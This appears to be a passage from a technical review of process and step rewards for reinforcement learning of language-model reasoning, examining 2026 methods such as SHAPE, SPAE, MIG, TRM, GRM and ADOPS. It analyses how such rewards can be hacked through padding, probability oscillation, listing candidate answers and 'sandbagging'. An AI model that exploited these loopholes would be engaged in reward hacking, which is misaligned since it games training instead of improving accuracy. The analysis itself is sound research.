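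A later method, *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, returns to plain success probabilities. It trains a model to estimate how likely a prefix is to end in a correct answer and rewards the change in that estimate after each token or step. It also uses these estimates to adjust the probabilities of other likely next tokens, as well as the one the policy generated.

### Step rewards from the training objective itself

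PRIME needs a second language model to supply its log-ratios. *PRL* (Process Reward Learning; Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) instead splits the reinforcement learning objective into steps, without a separate reward model or tree search.

The algebra is short for an objective that subtracts a KL penalty with coefficient β. The penalty on a solution is a log-ratio between the policy and the reference model, so it divides into one cost per token. With return-to-go credit, token t receives

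R − β Σⱼ₌ₜᵀ log [π(aⱼ|sⱼ) / π_ref(aⱼ|sⱼ)].

The best policy π* for this objective is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(R/β), so its log-ratio, β log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)], equals R minus a constant that depends only on the problem. Cui and colleagues describe this target for their reward model. A fully trained policy is therefore its own implicit process reward model, and each token's log-ratio is a change in soft value.

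At that point, the penalties from token t onwards equal R minus the soft value of sₜ. The credit therefore equals the soft value of sₜ, whatever the model writes next. This makes it only a baseline, so the policy stops changing.

PRIME adds a reward model's log-ratios as rewards, while the KL objective subtracts the policy's own log-ratios as penalties. If training starts from the reference model, these penalties are all zero at first and every token receives R. The penalties therefore give no new information about which steps lead to correct answers. They discourage tokens that training has already made more likely, which may keep the model's solutions varied. They also change which policy is best compared with using R alone, but only in the way the KL penalty is meant to.

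Yao and colleagues report that PRL improves reasoning and broadens the "reasoning boundary", roughly the range of problems that a model can solve. Such gains can be attributed to step-level credit only if the comparison run has the same KL penalty. If that run penalises each token only for its own log-ratio, it ignores the later penalties that the token leads to, so PRL's gain over it could come from optimising the penalised objective correctly.

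## Changed discounts, running maxima and end bonuses in methods of 2026

Four methods published in 2026 alter the difference of potentials, and each alteration changes what the differences add up to. Two try to shorten solutions, one does not penalise detours, and one adds a bonus for well-organised correct solutions.

### SHAPE: a discount that depends on length

*SHAPE* (Ai, Shan and colleagues, 2026) cuts each solution into K segments at tokens where the model's next-token prediction is uncertain. At each cut, it samples eight immediate answers from the model, each at most 16 tokens long. The potential Φ is the fraction of these answers that are correct. The prover is therefore the same model answering without further reasoning, so Φ does not measure whether the model would succeed if it continued to reason.

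The credit for segment k is

Aₖ = R + α[γₖΦ(sₖ₊₁) − Φ(sₖ)], with γₖ = max(γ_min, 1 − (1 − γ_min)Lₖ/L_ref).

Lₖ is the segment's length in tokens and L_ref is a reference length that the trainer sets. With γ_min = 0.9, the discount falls from 1 for a very short segment to 0.9 for one of L_ref tokens or more. The weight α is 0.3.

Returns are otherwise undiscounted, so the discounts do not match and the potentials no longer cancel. Over a whole solution, the added terms sum to

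Φ(s_{K+1}) − Φ(s₁) + Σₖ (γₖ − 1)Φ(sₖ₊₁).

The first two terms are the usual ones. The remaining sum is never positive and acts as a length penalty. For segments shorter than L_ref, it equals −0.1/L_ref times the number of tokens, with each token weighted by the potential at the end of its segment. Tokens add no penalty while the model cannot yet answer, and the full penalty once it can. For a solution with eight segments of L_ref tokens, the penalty before weighting is 0.6 if the model can answer from the third segment onwards, and 0.2 if it can answer only from the seventh.

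Ai and colleagues intend this. They call the penalty a "reasoning tax" and argue that keeping the original best policy would be a mistake, because the outcome reward does not penalize long solutions. Instead of invariance, they prove the weaker property that a correct solution always earns more than a wrong one if α is below 0.5. Their proof counts R once per segment. If R counts only once, a correct solution of eight segments still earns at least 0.49 more than any wrong solution to the same problem.

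This protection applies only to a policy that is free to write anything, as with a learned terminal score. Among imperfect policies, a less accurate one can earn more reward if its length penalty is small enough.

SHAPE uses own-step credit, so training does not exactly maximise the total reward. The term −αΦ(sₖ) is then only a baseline, and the choice of segment depends on R + αγₖΦ(sₖ₊₁). A segment is penalised for its own length but not for the length of the segments it leads to, and it gets more credit if it makes the answer available soon. SHAPE also gives more of a segment's credit to the tokens where the model was most uncertain.

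The table shows average accuracy and tokens per solution on five mathematics test sets, with GRPO as the outcome-only baseline. MRT, an earlier method by Qu and colleagues, credits each segment with R + α(R − Φ(sₖ)).

| Model | GRPO | MRT | SHAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 52.1%, 6,111 tokens | 51.9%, 4,632 | 54.7%, 4,165 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 55.6%, 5,416 | 57.1%, 4,238 | 59.4%, 3,765 |
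| Qwen3-4B | 74.4%, 9,650 | 74.2%, 8,295 | 77.5%, 7,404 |

SHAPE scores 2.6 to 3.8 points higher than GRPO and uses 23 to 32% fewer tokens. Training with eight segments takes 1.17 times as long as training with one.

The length-dependent discount explains only part of the shortening. On AIME 2024, the first model wrote 8,772 tokens per solution after GRPO and 6,164 after SHAPE. With a fixed discount of 0.9, which is the same for segments of any length, it wrote 6,955, so about 70% of the reduction remained. MRT does not penalise length either, and its solutions averaged 6,577 tokens. All these runs capped solutions at 8,192 tokens during training. A solution that hits the cap before answering presumably fails, so the outcome reward already favours shorter solutions, and finer credit may help a model learn to write them sooner. In testing, the GRPO model also sometimes reached the 32,768-token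 limit, which Ai and colleagues attribute to repetitive loops.

Ai and colleagues criticise MRT for rewarding "sandbagging", in which a model lowers its estimated chance of success to get more credit for recovering. The expected gradient contains no such incentive. MRT's credit equals (1 + α)R − αΦ(sₖ), which is return-to-go credit with the true outcome at the end. Φ(sₖ) is therefore only a baseline, and the segment that lowered it gets no credit for the later recovery. Ai and colleagues saw late spikes in how often the potential fell under MRT, but noisy training could also cause these.

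Too large a penalty is harmful. With γ_min = 0.7, solutions on AIME 2024 shrank to 4,580 tokens and accuracy collapsed. Ai and colleagues attribute this to the sign of the reward. A rise from 5/8 to 7/8 then earns 0.7 × 0.875 − 0.625 = −0.01, which penalizes progress. They calculate that γ_min must exceed 0.875 to prevent this and call collapse inevitable below that value. But a run with γ_min = 0.8 reached 36.3% accuracy, against 37.1% for the standard setting. The sign of a single reward also matters little, because training compares alternative segments from the same prefix. A better explanation is that the penalty per token at γ_min = 0.7 is three times as high as in the standard setting.

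### SPAE: checking after the answer is found

SHAPE penalizes all text the model writes once it can answer. *Step Potential Advantage Estimation* (SPAE; Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) more directly targets models that have solved a problem but keep checking and sometimes abandon the right answer.

After each step, the trainer inserts the words "Final Answer" and lets the model write five continuations of at most ten tokens. Confidence c is high when the model's next-token probabilities in these continuations are concentrated on few options. Correctness a is the average probability that the model gives to the tokens of the reference answer. Both lie between 0 and 1, and the potential is

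Φ = 1.5ac + 0.5a − c.

The potential is 1 for a model that is confident in the right answer, −1 for one that is confident in a wrong answer, and about 0 for one that is highly uncertain. It differs from a success probability because a model committed to a wrong answer scores lower than one still exploring, even if both would answer wrongly now.

The credit for every token in step k is

(R − R̄) × f + ξg,

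where R̄ is the average outcome of the group. The factor f is 1 − α(1 − e^{−C}), and C counts the earlier steps with a potential above 0.9. With α = 0.5, f is 1 before any such step, 0.68 after one, 0.57 after two and close to 0.5 after many. The term g rewards the change in potential. The trainer rescales all changes in the batch to lie between 0 and 1, takes the exponential and subtracts the batch average. The weight ξ is 0.5.

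The exponential makes rises count for more than falls. If the largest fall and the largest rise in a batch are both 1.8, they become 1.00 and 2.72, while no change becomes 1.65. The fall and the rise then add up to 3.72, more than the 3.30 for two steps that change nothing, so a trainer who summed these rewards would encourage the model to go back and forth. SPAE avoids this by using own-step credit, so a step that lowers the potential gets no credit for the later recovery. SPAE still favours steps with unpredictable effects. A step that is equally likely to cause the largest rise or the largest fall averages 1.86, more than the 1.65 for no change, although its average change is zero.

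The factor f reduces the positive credit for late checks in a correct solution, but in a wrong solution it also reduces the blame for the check that overturned the right answer. Since f is fixed before the model chooses its next step, on average it only weakens learning at that prefix and does not favour stopping over checking. However, the formulas define f for reasoning steps, and if the closing summary keeps its full credit, f does favour stopping.

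In the experiments, f shortened solutions. Wu and colleagues trained three models on mathematics problems and compared SPAE with DAPO and RF-B, two methods related to GRPO that reward only the outcome. The table gives average accuracy and solution length over five mathematics test sets and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | DAPO | RF-B | SPAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 62.73%, 8,213 tokens | 62.41%, 7,964 | 63.86%, 6,825 |
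| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 60.14%, 9,799 | 59.45%, 9,133 | 60.21%, 8,019 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 70.02%, 7,746 | 69.40%, 7,849 | 70.77%, 7,250 |

Accuracy rises by 1.13, 0.07 and 0.75 points over the better baseline for each model. The reductions in length are more consistent. On the first model, removing g lowered accuracy to 62.47%, almost the same as RF-B, but kept solutions short at 6,773 tokens. Removing f left accuracy at 63.98% and lengthened solutions to 7,517 tokens. The potential differences therefore seem to account for the accuracy, and f for most of the reduction in length.

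Wu and colleagues count a solution as a right-to-wrong failure if its potential exceeded 0.9 at some step but its final answer was wrong. They report these failures as a share of all wrong solutions to the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems.

| First model, trained with | Accuracy (%) | Right-to-wrong rate (%) | Checking tokens in correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| (no further training) | 46.04 | 8.10 | 1,511 |
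| DAPO | 48.86 | 9.50 | 1,787 |
| RF-B | 48.65 | 6.29 | 1,313 |
| SPAE | 51.05 | 2.65 | 614 |

The rates correspond to about 42, 47, 31 and 12 failures among 960 solutions (16 for each of 60 problems). SPAE had about 19 fewer failures than RF-B and about 23 more correct answers. Having fewer overturned answers could therefore explain most of its lead on these problems, but only if nearly all the overturned answers would otherwise have stayed correct.

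The measure uses the same potential that SPAE trains on, so a drop might partly reflect the model adapting to the probe. Wu and colleagues checked the probe on the original model by using a much larger one, Qwen3-235B, to find the step where each solution first established the answer. The potential passed 0.9 at the same step in 86.0% of cases and earlier in 10.5%. In the early cases, the model may have guessed the right answer before deriving it, and a later switch to a different answer would not be a failure of checking.

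### Marginal information gain: paying for new records

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models*, also measure progress by the probability of the reference answer, but without sampling any answers. For each prefix they compute ℓ, the average log-probability per token that the model assigns to the reference answer if it comes next. They then reward a step only if it sets a record:

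hₖ = max(hₖ₋₁, ℓₖ), gₖ = max(0, ℓₖ − hₖ₋₁),

where h₀ = ℓ₀ is the level for the problem alone. They call gₖ the marginal information gain (MIG).

The record h looks like extra memory, and Wang and colleagues add it to the state. Text does not need this addition. A prefix contains all shorter prefixes, so for a given version of the model it determines every earlier level and their maximum. The record is therefore a potential like any other, and gₖ = hₖ − hₖ₋₁. The rewards telescope to

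g₁ + … + g_K = max(ℓ₀, …, ℓ_K) − ℓ₀.

The terminal potential is the highest level the solution reached, even if the model later abandoned that line of reasoning. It is neither zero nor the outcome, so the shaping theorem does not apply. The table compares this rule with plain differences and with rewarding every rise while ignoring falls.

| Levels ℓ during the solution | Plain differences | Running maximum | Every rise paid |
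|---|---|---|---|
| −2, −1, −0.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| −2, −0.2, −1.5 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| −2, −1, −2, −1, −2, −1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

The second solution gets close to the answer and then moves away from it. Plain differences subtract reward for the fall, whereas the running maximum gives this solution the same total as the first. The third solution repeatedly moves closer and then away. Each extra cycle adds 1 if the trainer rewards every rise, but adds nothing under the running maximum, where the total cannot exceed −ℓ₀.

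Wang and colleagues introduce the running maximum to stop a model from lowering the probability of the answer and then earning a reward by raising it again. A sum of plain differences already prevents this, so the maximum is needed only if the trainer ignores falls in probability. Unlike plain differences, the maximum lets a model try an idea that makes the answer look less likely without losing reward.

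That tolerance also makes the reward sensitive to chance. Suppose the level varies only with the wording, independently at each step, with standard deviation σ. The total reward from the running maximum then averages about 1.5σ after 9 steps and 2.5σ after 99. Rewarding every rise would give about 5σ and 56σ. The running maximum is far safer, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that longer solutions still have more chances to set a record. A model might also raise the maximum by listing possible answers, since the right one would probably become more likely just after it is mentioned.

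The first version of the paper, titled *Discovering Process–Outcome Credit in Multi-Step LLM Reasoning* (2026), described the signal as hard to hack. The later version is more cautious and states that the telescoping identity does not imply that the best policy stays the same.

The method measures progress step by step but gives every reasoning token in a solution the same credit. It sets that credit by adding up the solution's gains and comparing the sum with those of the other solutions to the problem. These solutions all share ℓ₀, so it cancels in the comparison and leaves a bonus for the highest level reached. A variant that distributed the same total unevenly over the steps scored slightly lower, averaging 64.4% against 64.9% over four text test sets.

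The full method also fine-tunes the model on its own correct solutions and, for problems with images, reduces the rewards when the model would give the answer almost as high a probability with a blank image. Wang and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter models separately on each of eight datasets and compared the full method with outcome-only GRPO. The full method scored higher on all eight, by 2.2 points on GSM8K (81.0% to 83.2%), 2.5 on MATH (58.0% to 60.5%) and 6 to 11 on the others. They also trained Qwen2.5 models on broader data and tested them on other datasets. The full method raised average accuracy on text from 63.9% to 65.1% for the 3B model and from 70.8% to 73.5% for the 7B model. Each result comes from a single run.

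Results for the 3B models with some parts removed help to separate the contributions. Each figure is an average over four test sets.

| Training signal | Text (%) | Images and text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 63.9 | 54.2 |
| MIG without outcome | 63.0 | 52.1 |
| Outcome and MIG | 64.9 | 53.0 |
| Outcome, MIG and fine-tuning on own correct solutions | 65.1 | 59.0 |

All four runs also rewarded correct formatting, and the last two used the blank-image comparison on problems with images. On text, MIG seems to add about a point. On images, adding MIG and the blank-image comparison to the outcome reward lowered the average, and the gain appeared only with fine-tuning. The outcome-only runs did not include this fine-tuning, so the large gains on single datasets are weak evidence for the running maximum. The running maximum had a weight of only 0.01 in the training objective, compared with 1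 for the outcome and format rewards.

In its favour, the method is cheap. The known answer needs only to be scored, not generated, and this lengthened training by about 7%.

### A quality bonus for correct solutions

The last method uses a potential difference only in its justification. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, reward well-organised reasoning that avoids needless branches and repeated checks. They used the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 to compare pairs of correct solutions by these standards and trained an 8-billion-parameter Thinking Reward Model (TRM) on 103,000 such comparisons. If q is the TRM's score for a finished solution, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1, the reward is

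r = R(1 − α + αq), with α = 0.2.

A wrong solution earns 0 and a correct one between 0.8 and 1.

Zhang and colleagues claim that this reward has exactly the same set of best policies as R. Their argument runs as follows.

1. They define the potential of a prefix as its TRM score if the final answer is correct and as 0 if it is not.
2. They add the differences between successive prefixes. The intermediate scores cancel, and they set the score of the problem alone to zero.
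3. What remains is the TRM score of the finished solution, multiplied by R. This is the bonus in the formula.
4. They apply the shaping theorem to conclude that the bonus cannot change the best policies.

The first step departs from the theorem because the correctness of the final answer is not yet known at an intermediate prefix. That alone would be easy to repair, but the last step departs more seriously because the terminal potential is a learned score instead of zero.

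The missing condition can be seen in the proof. Zhang and colleagues subtract αTRM(s) from the best achievable return at every state s and show that the result satisfies the equation for the shaped task. At a finished solution, nothing remains to be earned, so the future return is zero in both tasks, but the subtraction requires it to be −αTRM(s) in the shaped task. These values agree only if the score of a finished solution is zero, in which case there would be no bonus.

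A small example contradicts the claim. Suppose a problem has two correct solutions with quality scores of 0.9 and 0.3, and no other correct solution scores above 0.9. Under R, a policy that writes either of them is optimal. Under the new reward, the first earns 0.98 and the second 0.86, so only the policy that always writes the first remains optimal.

One direction of the claim holds. Wrong solutions earn nothing and correct ones earn at least 0.8, so a policy that can write any text and is best under r always writes a correct solution when one exists. It is therefore also best under R. This follows from multiplying by R, not from using potentials. The bonus selects among the policies that are best under R, as Zhang and colleagues intend.

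For imperfect policies, the expected reward on a problem is the accuracy multiplied by a number between 0.8 and 1. A policy that is correct 50% of the time with an average quality of 0.9 has an expected reward of 0.490, while one that is correct 55% of the time with an average quality of 0.2 has an expected reward of 0.462. Training would therefore favor the less accurate policy. The possible loss of accuracy is limited, because the favored policy must be at least 80% as accurate as the other.

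GRPO weakens that limit because dividing by the standard deviation cancels α when all solutions to a problem are correct. The tidiest solution then gets the same credit at α = 0.2 as at α = 0.01. Zhang and colleagues consider this useful because the outcome reward alone gives no signal in such a group, but the update then comes entirely from the learned score.

They also state a lower bound on how much one update improves the policy, in the same form as the theorem for process advantage verifiers. The bound implies a gain whenever the TRM distinguishes between steps. But if the model already answers a problem correctly every time, the TRM can still score one correct solution higher than another, even though accuracy cannot rise.

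The measured gains do not depend on either theorem. Zhang and colleagues trained each of three models both with the outcome reward alone and with the quality bonus added. The table gives averages over five sets of science and general reasoning questions and five sets of mathematics problems.

| Model | Science and general reasoning (%) | Mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.3 → 19.4 | 32.5 → 35.7 |
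| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.9 → 31.1 | 44.0 → 46.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 27.9 → 31.8 | 20.4 → 24.2 |

Training the 7B model took about 11% more GPU time. Replacing the TRM with an existing PRM in the same formula gave smaller gains over the outcome reward, of 0.2 to 2.8 points.

The bonus never separates correct solutions from wrong ones during training, so its effect on accuracy must be indirect. The habits it rewards may also make errors less likely. The TRM was trained only on correct solutions, yet using it to choose among 16 solutions by Qwen3-8B to each AIME 2024 problem raised accuracy from 44.7% to 64.0%.

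## Corrections that restore the original optimum: GRM and ADOPS

The 2026 methods described so far start from a difference of potentials and then change it. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026) instead start from any step reward, whether or not it measures progress, and correct it so that it cannot change the best policy. Their short conference abstract, *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, adapts two methods the group had developed for agents in games and mazes: generalised reward matching (GRM) and action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS).

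### Taking a reward back later

Agents that rarely receive a reward often get a bonus for exploring, for example by visiting unfamiliar places. The bonus can distract them from the task. An agent may turn left and right on the spot to collect more of it, much as a language model may pad a solution with steps that score well. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias et al., 2024) describes a method that gives the bonus but subtracts it later in the same episode. For a language model, an episode is one solution.

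In the simplest version, the agent receives every bonus as usual and repays the total on the last step. GRM allows other repayment schedules. If Fᵢ is the reward for step i and m(t,i) is the share of it that the trainer takes back at step t, the corrected reward without discounting is

F′ₜ = Fₜ − Σᵢ m(t,i) Fᵢ.

The shares for each reward must sum to 1, so that the trainer subtracts the reward exactly once, and it must not subtract any share before the step that earned the reward. The original rewards also must not depend on later actions. Forbes and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, GRM covers the same rewards as potential-based shaping that preserves the best policies. One permitted schedule subtracts every reward immediately, which leaves no step reward.

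When the discount factor γ is below 1, cancelling an earlier reward requires a larger subtraction the longer it is delayed. With γ = 0.99, cancelling a reward of 1 after 500 steps requires subtracting about 150. Language-model training usually sets γ to 1, which avoids this problem.

### Subtracting the solution's mean

For language models, Forbes and colleagues use a very simple correction. They subtract the mean step reward of a solution from each of its step rewards:

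F′ₜ = Fₜ − F̄.

The corrected rewards sum to zero, so the total reward for every solution is R. The expected total therefore ranks all policies, including imperfect ones, by accuracy. The sum is zero however many steps the model writes, which avoids the length bias that Cheng and colleagues saw when they subtracted the average of other solutions.

The table shows the correction applied to a correct solution with four steps and a mean step reward of 0.6. For comparison, the last two columns show repayment on the last step. Both credits are returns-to-go and include R = 1.

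| Step | Original reward | Minus the mean | Credit | Repaid at the end | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | +0.3 | 1.0 | +0.9 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.7 | +0.1 | 0.7 | +0.7 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.6 | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 1.0 | −1.8 | −0.8 |

When the step rewards are all subtracted at the end, each step's credit is R minus the rewards for earlier steps. Those earlier rewards are fixed before the model writes the step, so they act only as a baseline and leave the expected gradient unchanged.

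Subtracting the mean lacks this property because the mean includes the rewards of later steps. The correction at step 1 therefore subtracts a share of the rewards for steps 2 to 4. Forbes and colleagues deliberately drop the condition that forbids this and state that the correction still preserves the best policies. That is true when the trainer judges a solution by its total reward, but not when it credits each step with its return-to-go.

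Suppose the model could write a different last step that scores 1.0 instead of 0.6. The mean would rise to 0.7, and the corrected reward for the last step would be +0.3 instead of 0. The first three steps would lose 0.1 each, so the total would stay the same. But return-to-go credit for the last step excludes earlier rewards, so training would favour the higher-scoring step. If that step led to a correct answer 50% of the time and the original one 60% of the time, their average credits would be 0.8 and 0.6, and training would favour the less accurate step.

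In general, the credit for step t is R + (t − 1)F̄, once we remove the part that is fixed in advance. The first step receives only R, and the incentive to raise the average score grows with each later step. A trainer could avoid this by crediting every step with the total for the whole solution, but that total is R, so the step rewards would no longer affect training.

Bahrpeyma (2026) identifies a similar limit in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a review of rewards that change during training. The theorem on changing potentials requires each potential to be known at the time of the decision, so it does not cover rewards that depend on later information. The mean of a solution is not known until the solution is finished.

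### How ADOPS adjusts correct and incorrect solutions

ADOPS allows the total step reward to depend on what the model does, provided that the best actions stay best. The original method needed a critic to estimate returns. The version for language models compares finished solutions instead, and treats correct and incorrect ones differently:

- If a correct solution has a lower total step reward than the best correct solution, the trainer adds the difference.
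- If an incorrect solution would match or beat the correct ones, the trainer subtracts enough to put it just below them. Otherwise its reward stays the same.

If the best correct solution has a total step reward of 6 and R = 1, every correct solution receives 7 and incorrect solutions receive less than 7. All correct solutions remain equally good, as they are under R alone.

Unlike GRM, ADOPS does not preserve the ranking of imperfect policies. In this example, a policy that is correct half the time and whose incorrect solutions total 0 averages 3.5. A policy that is correct only 10% of the time, but whose incorrect solutions all reach the upper limit, averages almost 7.

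The formulas also apply the comparison to the remaining steps from every prefix. This is harder in practice because separately sampled solutions to a problem rarely share any text beyond the problem, so most prefixes have no second solution for comparison.

### The test on VersaPRM data

Forbes and colleagues tested their corrections on data that Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected in *VersaPRM* to train a PRM for subjects beyond mathematics. The questions come from MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 domains. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 solutions to each question, and Zeng and colleagues kept 84,098 solutions to 5,750 questions.

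A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, then looked for the first wrong step in each solution. The researchers labelled every step before it 1 and the wrong step −1, and discarded all later steps. If the model found no error, they labelled every step 1.

Summing such labels rewards longer solutions. The example below shows the total reward, including R, for three solutions to one problem. The Delta column uses Gao and colleagues' rule, which makes the step rewards add up to the first step's score.

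| Solution | Raw labels | Delta | GRM | ADOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, four good steps | 5 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Correct, six good steps | 7 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Incorrect, nine good steps and then an error | 8 | 1 | 0 | just under 7 |

With the raw labels, the incorrect solution ranks first because its error comes late. All three corrections put both correct solutions above it.

Forbes and colleagues computed such totals for the whole dataset. They classified each solution by whether it was correct and whether it had the highest total among solutions to the same problem. The table gives the share of all solutions in each category.

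| Step reward | Correct, highest (%) | Correct, not highest (%) | Incorrect, highest (%) | Incorrect, not highest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw labels | 7.4 | 44.8 | 3.2 | 44.6 |
| Delta | 51.6 | 0.6 | 13.5 | 34.2 |
| GRM | 52.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 47.8 |
| ADOPS | 52.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 47.8 |

With raw labels, 86% of the correct solutions lost their top rank. A correct solution can lose it to a longer correct one with a higher total, so this figure does not show that incorrect solutions beat them. In such a case, the raw labels change which policies are best, since only the longest correct solution remains optimal, but they do not make the best policy less accurate. The 3.2% in the next column is more worrying and amounts to about 30% of all solutions with the highest total.

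Delta's even worse figure of 13.5% probably has a different cause. If the test used Delta as Gao and colleagues define it, with equal weights for R and the step rewards, a correct solution with a good first step earns 2 and an incorrect one earns at most 1. An incorrect solution can then have the highest total only if no correct solution to that problem has a good first step. Correct solutions almost never lost their top rank under Delta, so most of the 13.5% probably comes from problems that the model never solved in its 16 attempts.

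On those problems, GRM gives every solution a total of 0, so they all tie for the highest total. The table still counts none of them as incorrect solutions with the highest total, probably because Forbes and colleagues compared each solution with the highest positive total, and GRM gives no positive totals on these problems. The gap between Delta and GRM in this column is therefore weak evidence that Delta lets incorrect solutions displace correct ones.

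The 0.6% for Delta may be too favourable. With labels of 1 and −1, most correct solutions tie because they have the same first score. A PRM with graded scores would break these ties, and only the solutions with the highest first score would keep the top rank. The test also does not measure how often progress rewards would rank solutions wrongly, because the labels are not value differences.

GRM's corrected rewards always sum to zero, so its zeros would be the same for any dataset. ADOPS likewise puts correct solutions first by construction. The test is therefore mainly informative about the uncorrected labels. The model that assigned them had access to the reference answer, which a PRM normally does not. Even so, Zeng and colleagues estimated from a manual check that only about 75% of the solutions were labelled correctly.

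The abstract does not compare trained policies, and no full version or later training results seem to have appeared by October 2026. Rescoring existing solutions cannot show what a model would learn to write under a given reward. Evidence that summed step scores do harm comes from training runs such as those of Cheng and colleagues, which collapsed almost immediately.

### The price of a guarantee

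A guarantee about the best policy does not determine how quickly training approaches it. Bahrpeyma makes this point about potential-based shaping in general, and 2024 experiments by Forbes and colleagues show how much the speed can differ.

In one experiment, an agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a small grid. Its exploration bonus shrank each time it revisited a place. The table gives the number of training steps until the agent reliably reached the goal, followed by the average length of its later attempts. The γ = 0.995 runs in the table used the largest bonus tested with that discount.

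| Exploration bonus | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.95 million, 35.9 moves | did not converge |
| Uncorrected | 1.46 million, 37.3 | 6.07 million, 62.0 |
| Repaid at the end | 2.29 million, 37.1 | did not converge |
| Repaid after 10 steps | 1.01 million, 37.4 | 1.18 million, 37.6 |
| Repaid after 1 step | 5.39 million, 36.2 | 5.86 million, 35.7 |

All three repayment schedules have the same guarantee, but one was faster than the uncorrected bonus in both settings and another failed completely in the second. The uncorrected bonus led to much longer routes in the second setting, so the correction removed a real distraction. Subtracting the average bonus from earlier training before applying the correction also made a large difference. With this change, repayment at the end converged after 1.26 million steps in the second setting. Each figure seems to come from one training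 run with 16 parallel workers, so small differences mean little.

Forbes and colleagues attribute the speed to how long the agent takes to discover that the bonus is worthless. They delay subtracting the bonus so that the agent explores before it learns this. In easy tasks, the agent may learn to ignore the bonus before it solves the task, and the correction then slows the agent down.

The guarantee also did not ensure that training found the best policy within the available training time. In a second experiment, an agent had to walk along a cliff to a goal 13 moves away. An agent without a bonus learned the shortest route in about 500 episodes. After 5,000 episodes, only the agents without a bonus and those that repaid it after one step consistently took the shortest route. The others needed more moves on average, especially those that repaid the bonus after ten steps without first subtracting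 the average bonus.

This mechanism needs a learner that reacts to early rewards before it has learned about the later repayment, such as one with an imperfect critic. When a language model is trained with return-to-go credit and no critic, the credit for each step includes the repayment from the start. Repaying step scores at the end therefore only subtracts a baseline equal to the sum of the scores so far. This is probably a poor baseline, because the sum usually grows with every step, whereas a good baseline would follow the chance of success.

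The correction can also remove the effect that made progress rewards useful. Setlur and colleagues used own-step credit so that the prover would influence which steps the model learns, but a correction that turns the prover's values into a baseline removes that influence.

A compromise is to use the bias early and remove it later. Forbes and colleagues describe a method by Behboudian and co-workers that gradually lowers the weight of the added reward to zero, so the last part of training uses only the original objective. This requires choosing how fast the weight falls. If it falls too quickly, the model loses the help before it has learned much, but if it falls too slowly, the model may already have learned to exploit the reward.

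## What the gains over outcome-only reward show

Most methods that report gains from progress rewards do not meet the shaping condition. The table compares them with MRT, which meets it, and with GRM, which its developers have tested only on existing solutions. Gains are in percentage points of accuracy, relative to training on the outcome reward alone. They come from different models, test sets and training lengths, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Zhang also surveys such results without ranking them.

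| Method | Whose value | Estimate | Potential of a finished solution | Credit | Shaping condition | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta | A 7B model with eight attempts | PRM | None; the first step's score stays in the total | Return-to-go | Fails | +0.1 greedy, +0.9 sampled |
| VinePPO | Model in training | Nine rollouts per prefix | True outcome | Own-step | Not needed, adds no reward | PPO's best accuracy 1.5 to 3 times sooner |
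| Process advantage verifiers | Prover | Verifier trained on 20 rollouts per prefix | True outcome if values are exact | Own-step | Fails | +7 (2B), +6 (9B) |
| PRIME | Reference model (soft value) | Log-probability ratio | Learned score | Return-to-go | Fails | +4.1 |
| MRT | Model in training, answering at once | Short answers | True outcome | Return-to-go | Holds | −0.2 to +1.5 |
| SHAPE | Model in training, answering at once | Eight short answers | Share of short answers that are correct | Own-step | Fails on purpose | +2.6 to +3.8 |
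| SPAE | Model in training, answering at once | Five short answers | Correctness and confidence of short answers | Own-step | Fails | +0.1 to +1.1 |
| Marginal information gain | Model in training | Log-probability of the known answer | Highest level reached | Whole solution | Fails | +1.0 on text, −1.2 on images |
| Thinking Reward Model | None; scores quality | Learned score | Learned score, if correct | Whole solution | Fails | +2.0 to +3.9 |
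| GRM | Any step reward | Minus the solution's mean | Rewards sum to zero | Return-to-go | Holds for totals only | No training runs |

MRT was about as accurate as GRPO on two of three models. A PRIME variant tested by Cui and colleagues, with credit R − q(sₜ), also meets the condition. It scored 0.6 points higher than R alone, but 0.8 points lower when the small AIME set is excluded. The guarantee is therefore weak evidence that a method will help.

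Some descriptions of the field also apply the guarantee too broadly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls PRMs a direct application of potential-based shaping and gives the fraction of valid steps as an example of a potential. That fraction differs between finished solutions, so the guarantee does not cover it.

### Delta as a prover method

Delta and process advantage verifiers look like opposites, but they nearly coincide. Subtracting the previous score as a baseline turns Delta's return-to-go credit into

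R + α(pₜ − pₜ₋₁).

On average, this credit equals Q^π plus α times the progress under whatever policy the PRM's scores describe. Setlur and colleagues use the same credit, except at the first and last steps.

Delta's scores describe a best-of-8 prover built from a 7B model, because Gao and colleagues used hard labels from eight completions by that model. An ideal PRM trained on these labels predicts the prover's success rate. If a step raises the 7B model's chance of success from 0.4 to 1, the prover's chance rises only from 0.983 to 1. With α = 0.2, the step receives about 0.003 in extra credit. With the α = 5 that Setlur and colleagues used for Gemma 2B, a prover whose chance rose from 0.4 to 1 would add 3.0 in credit.

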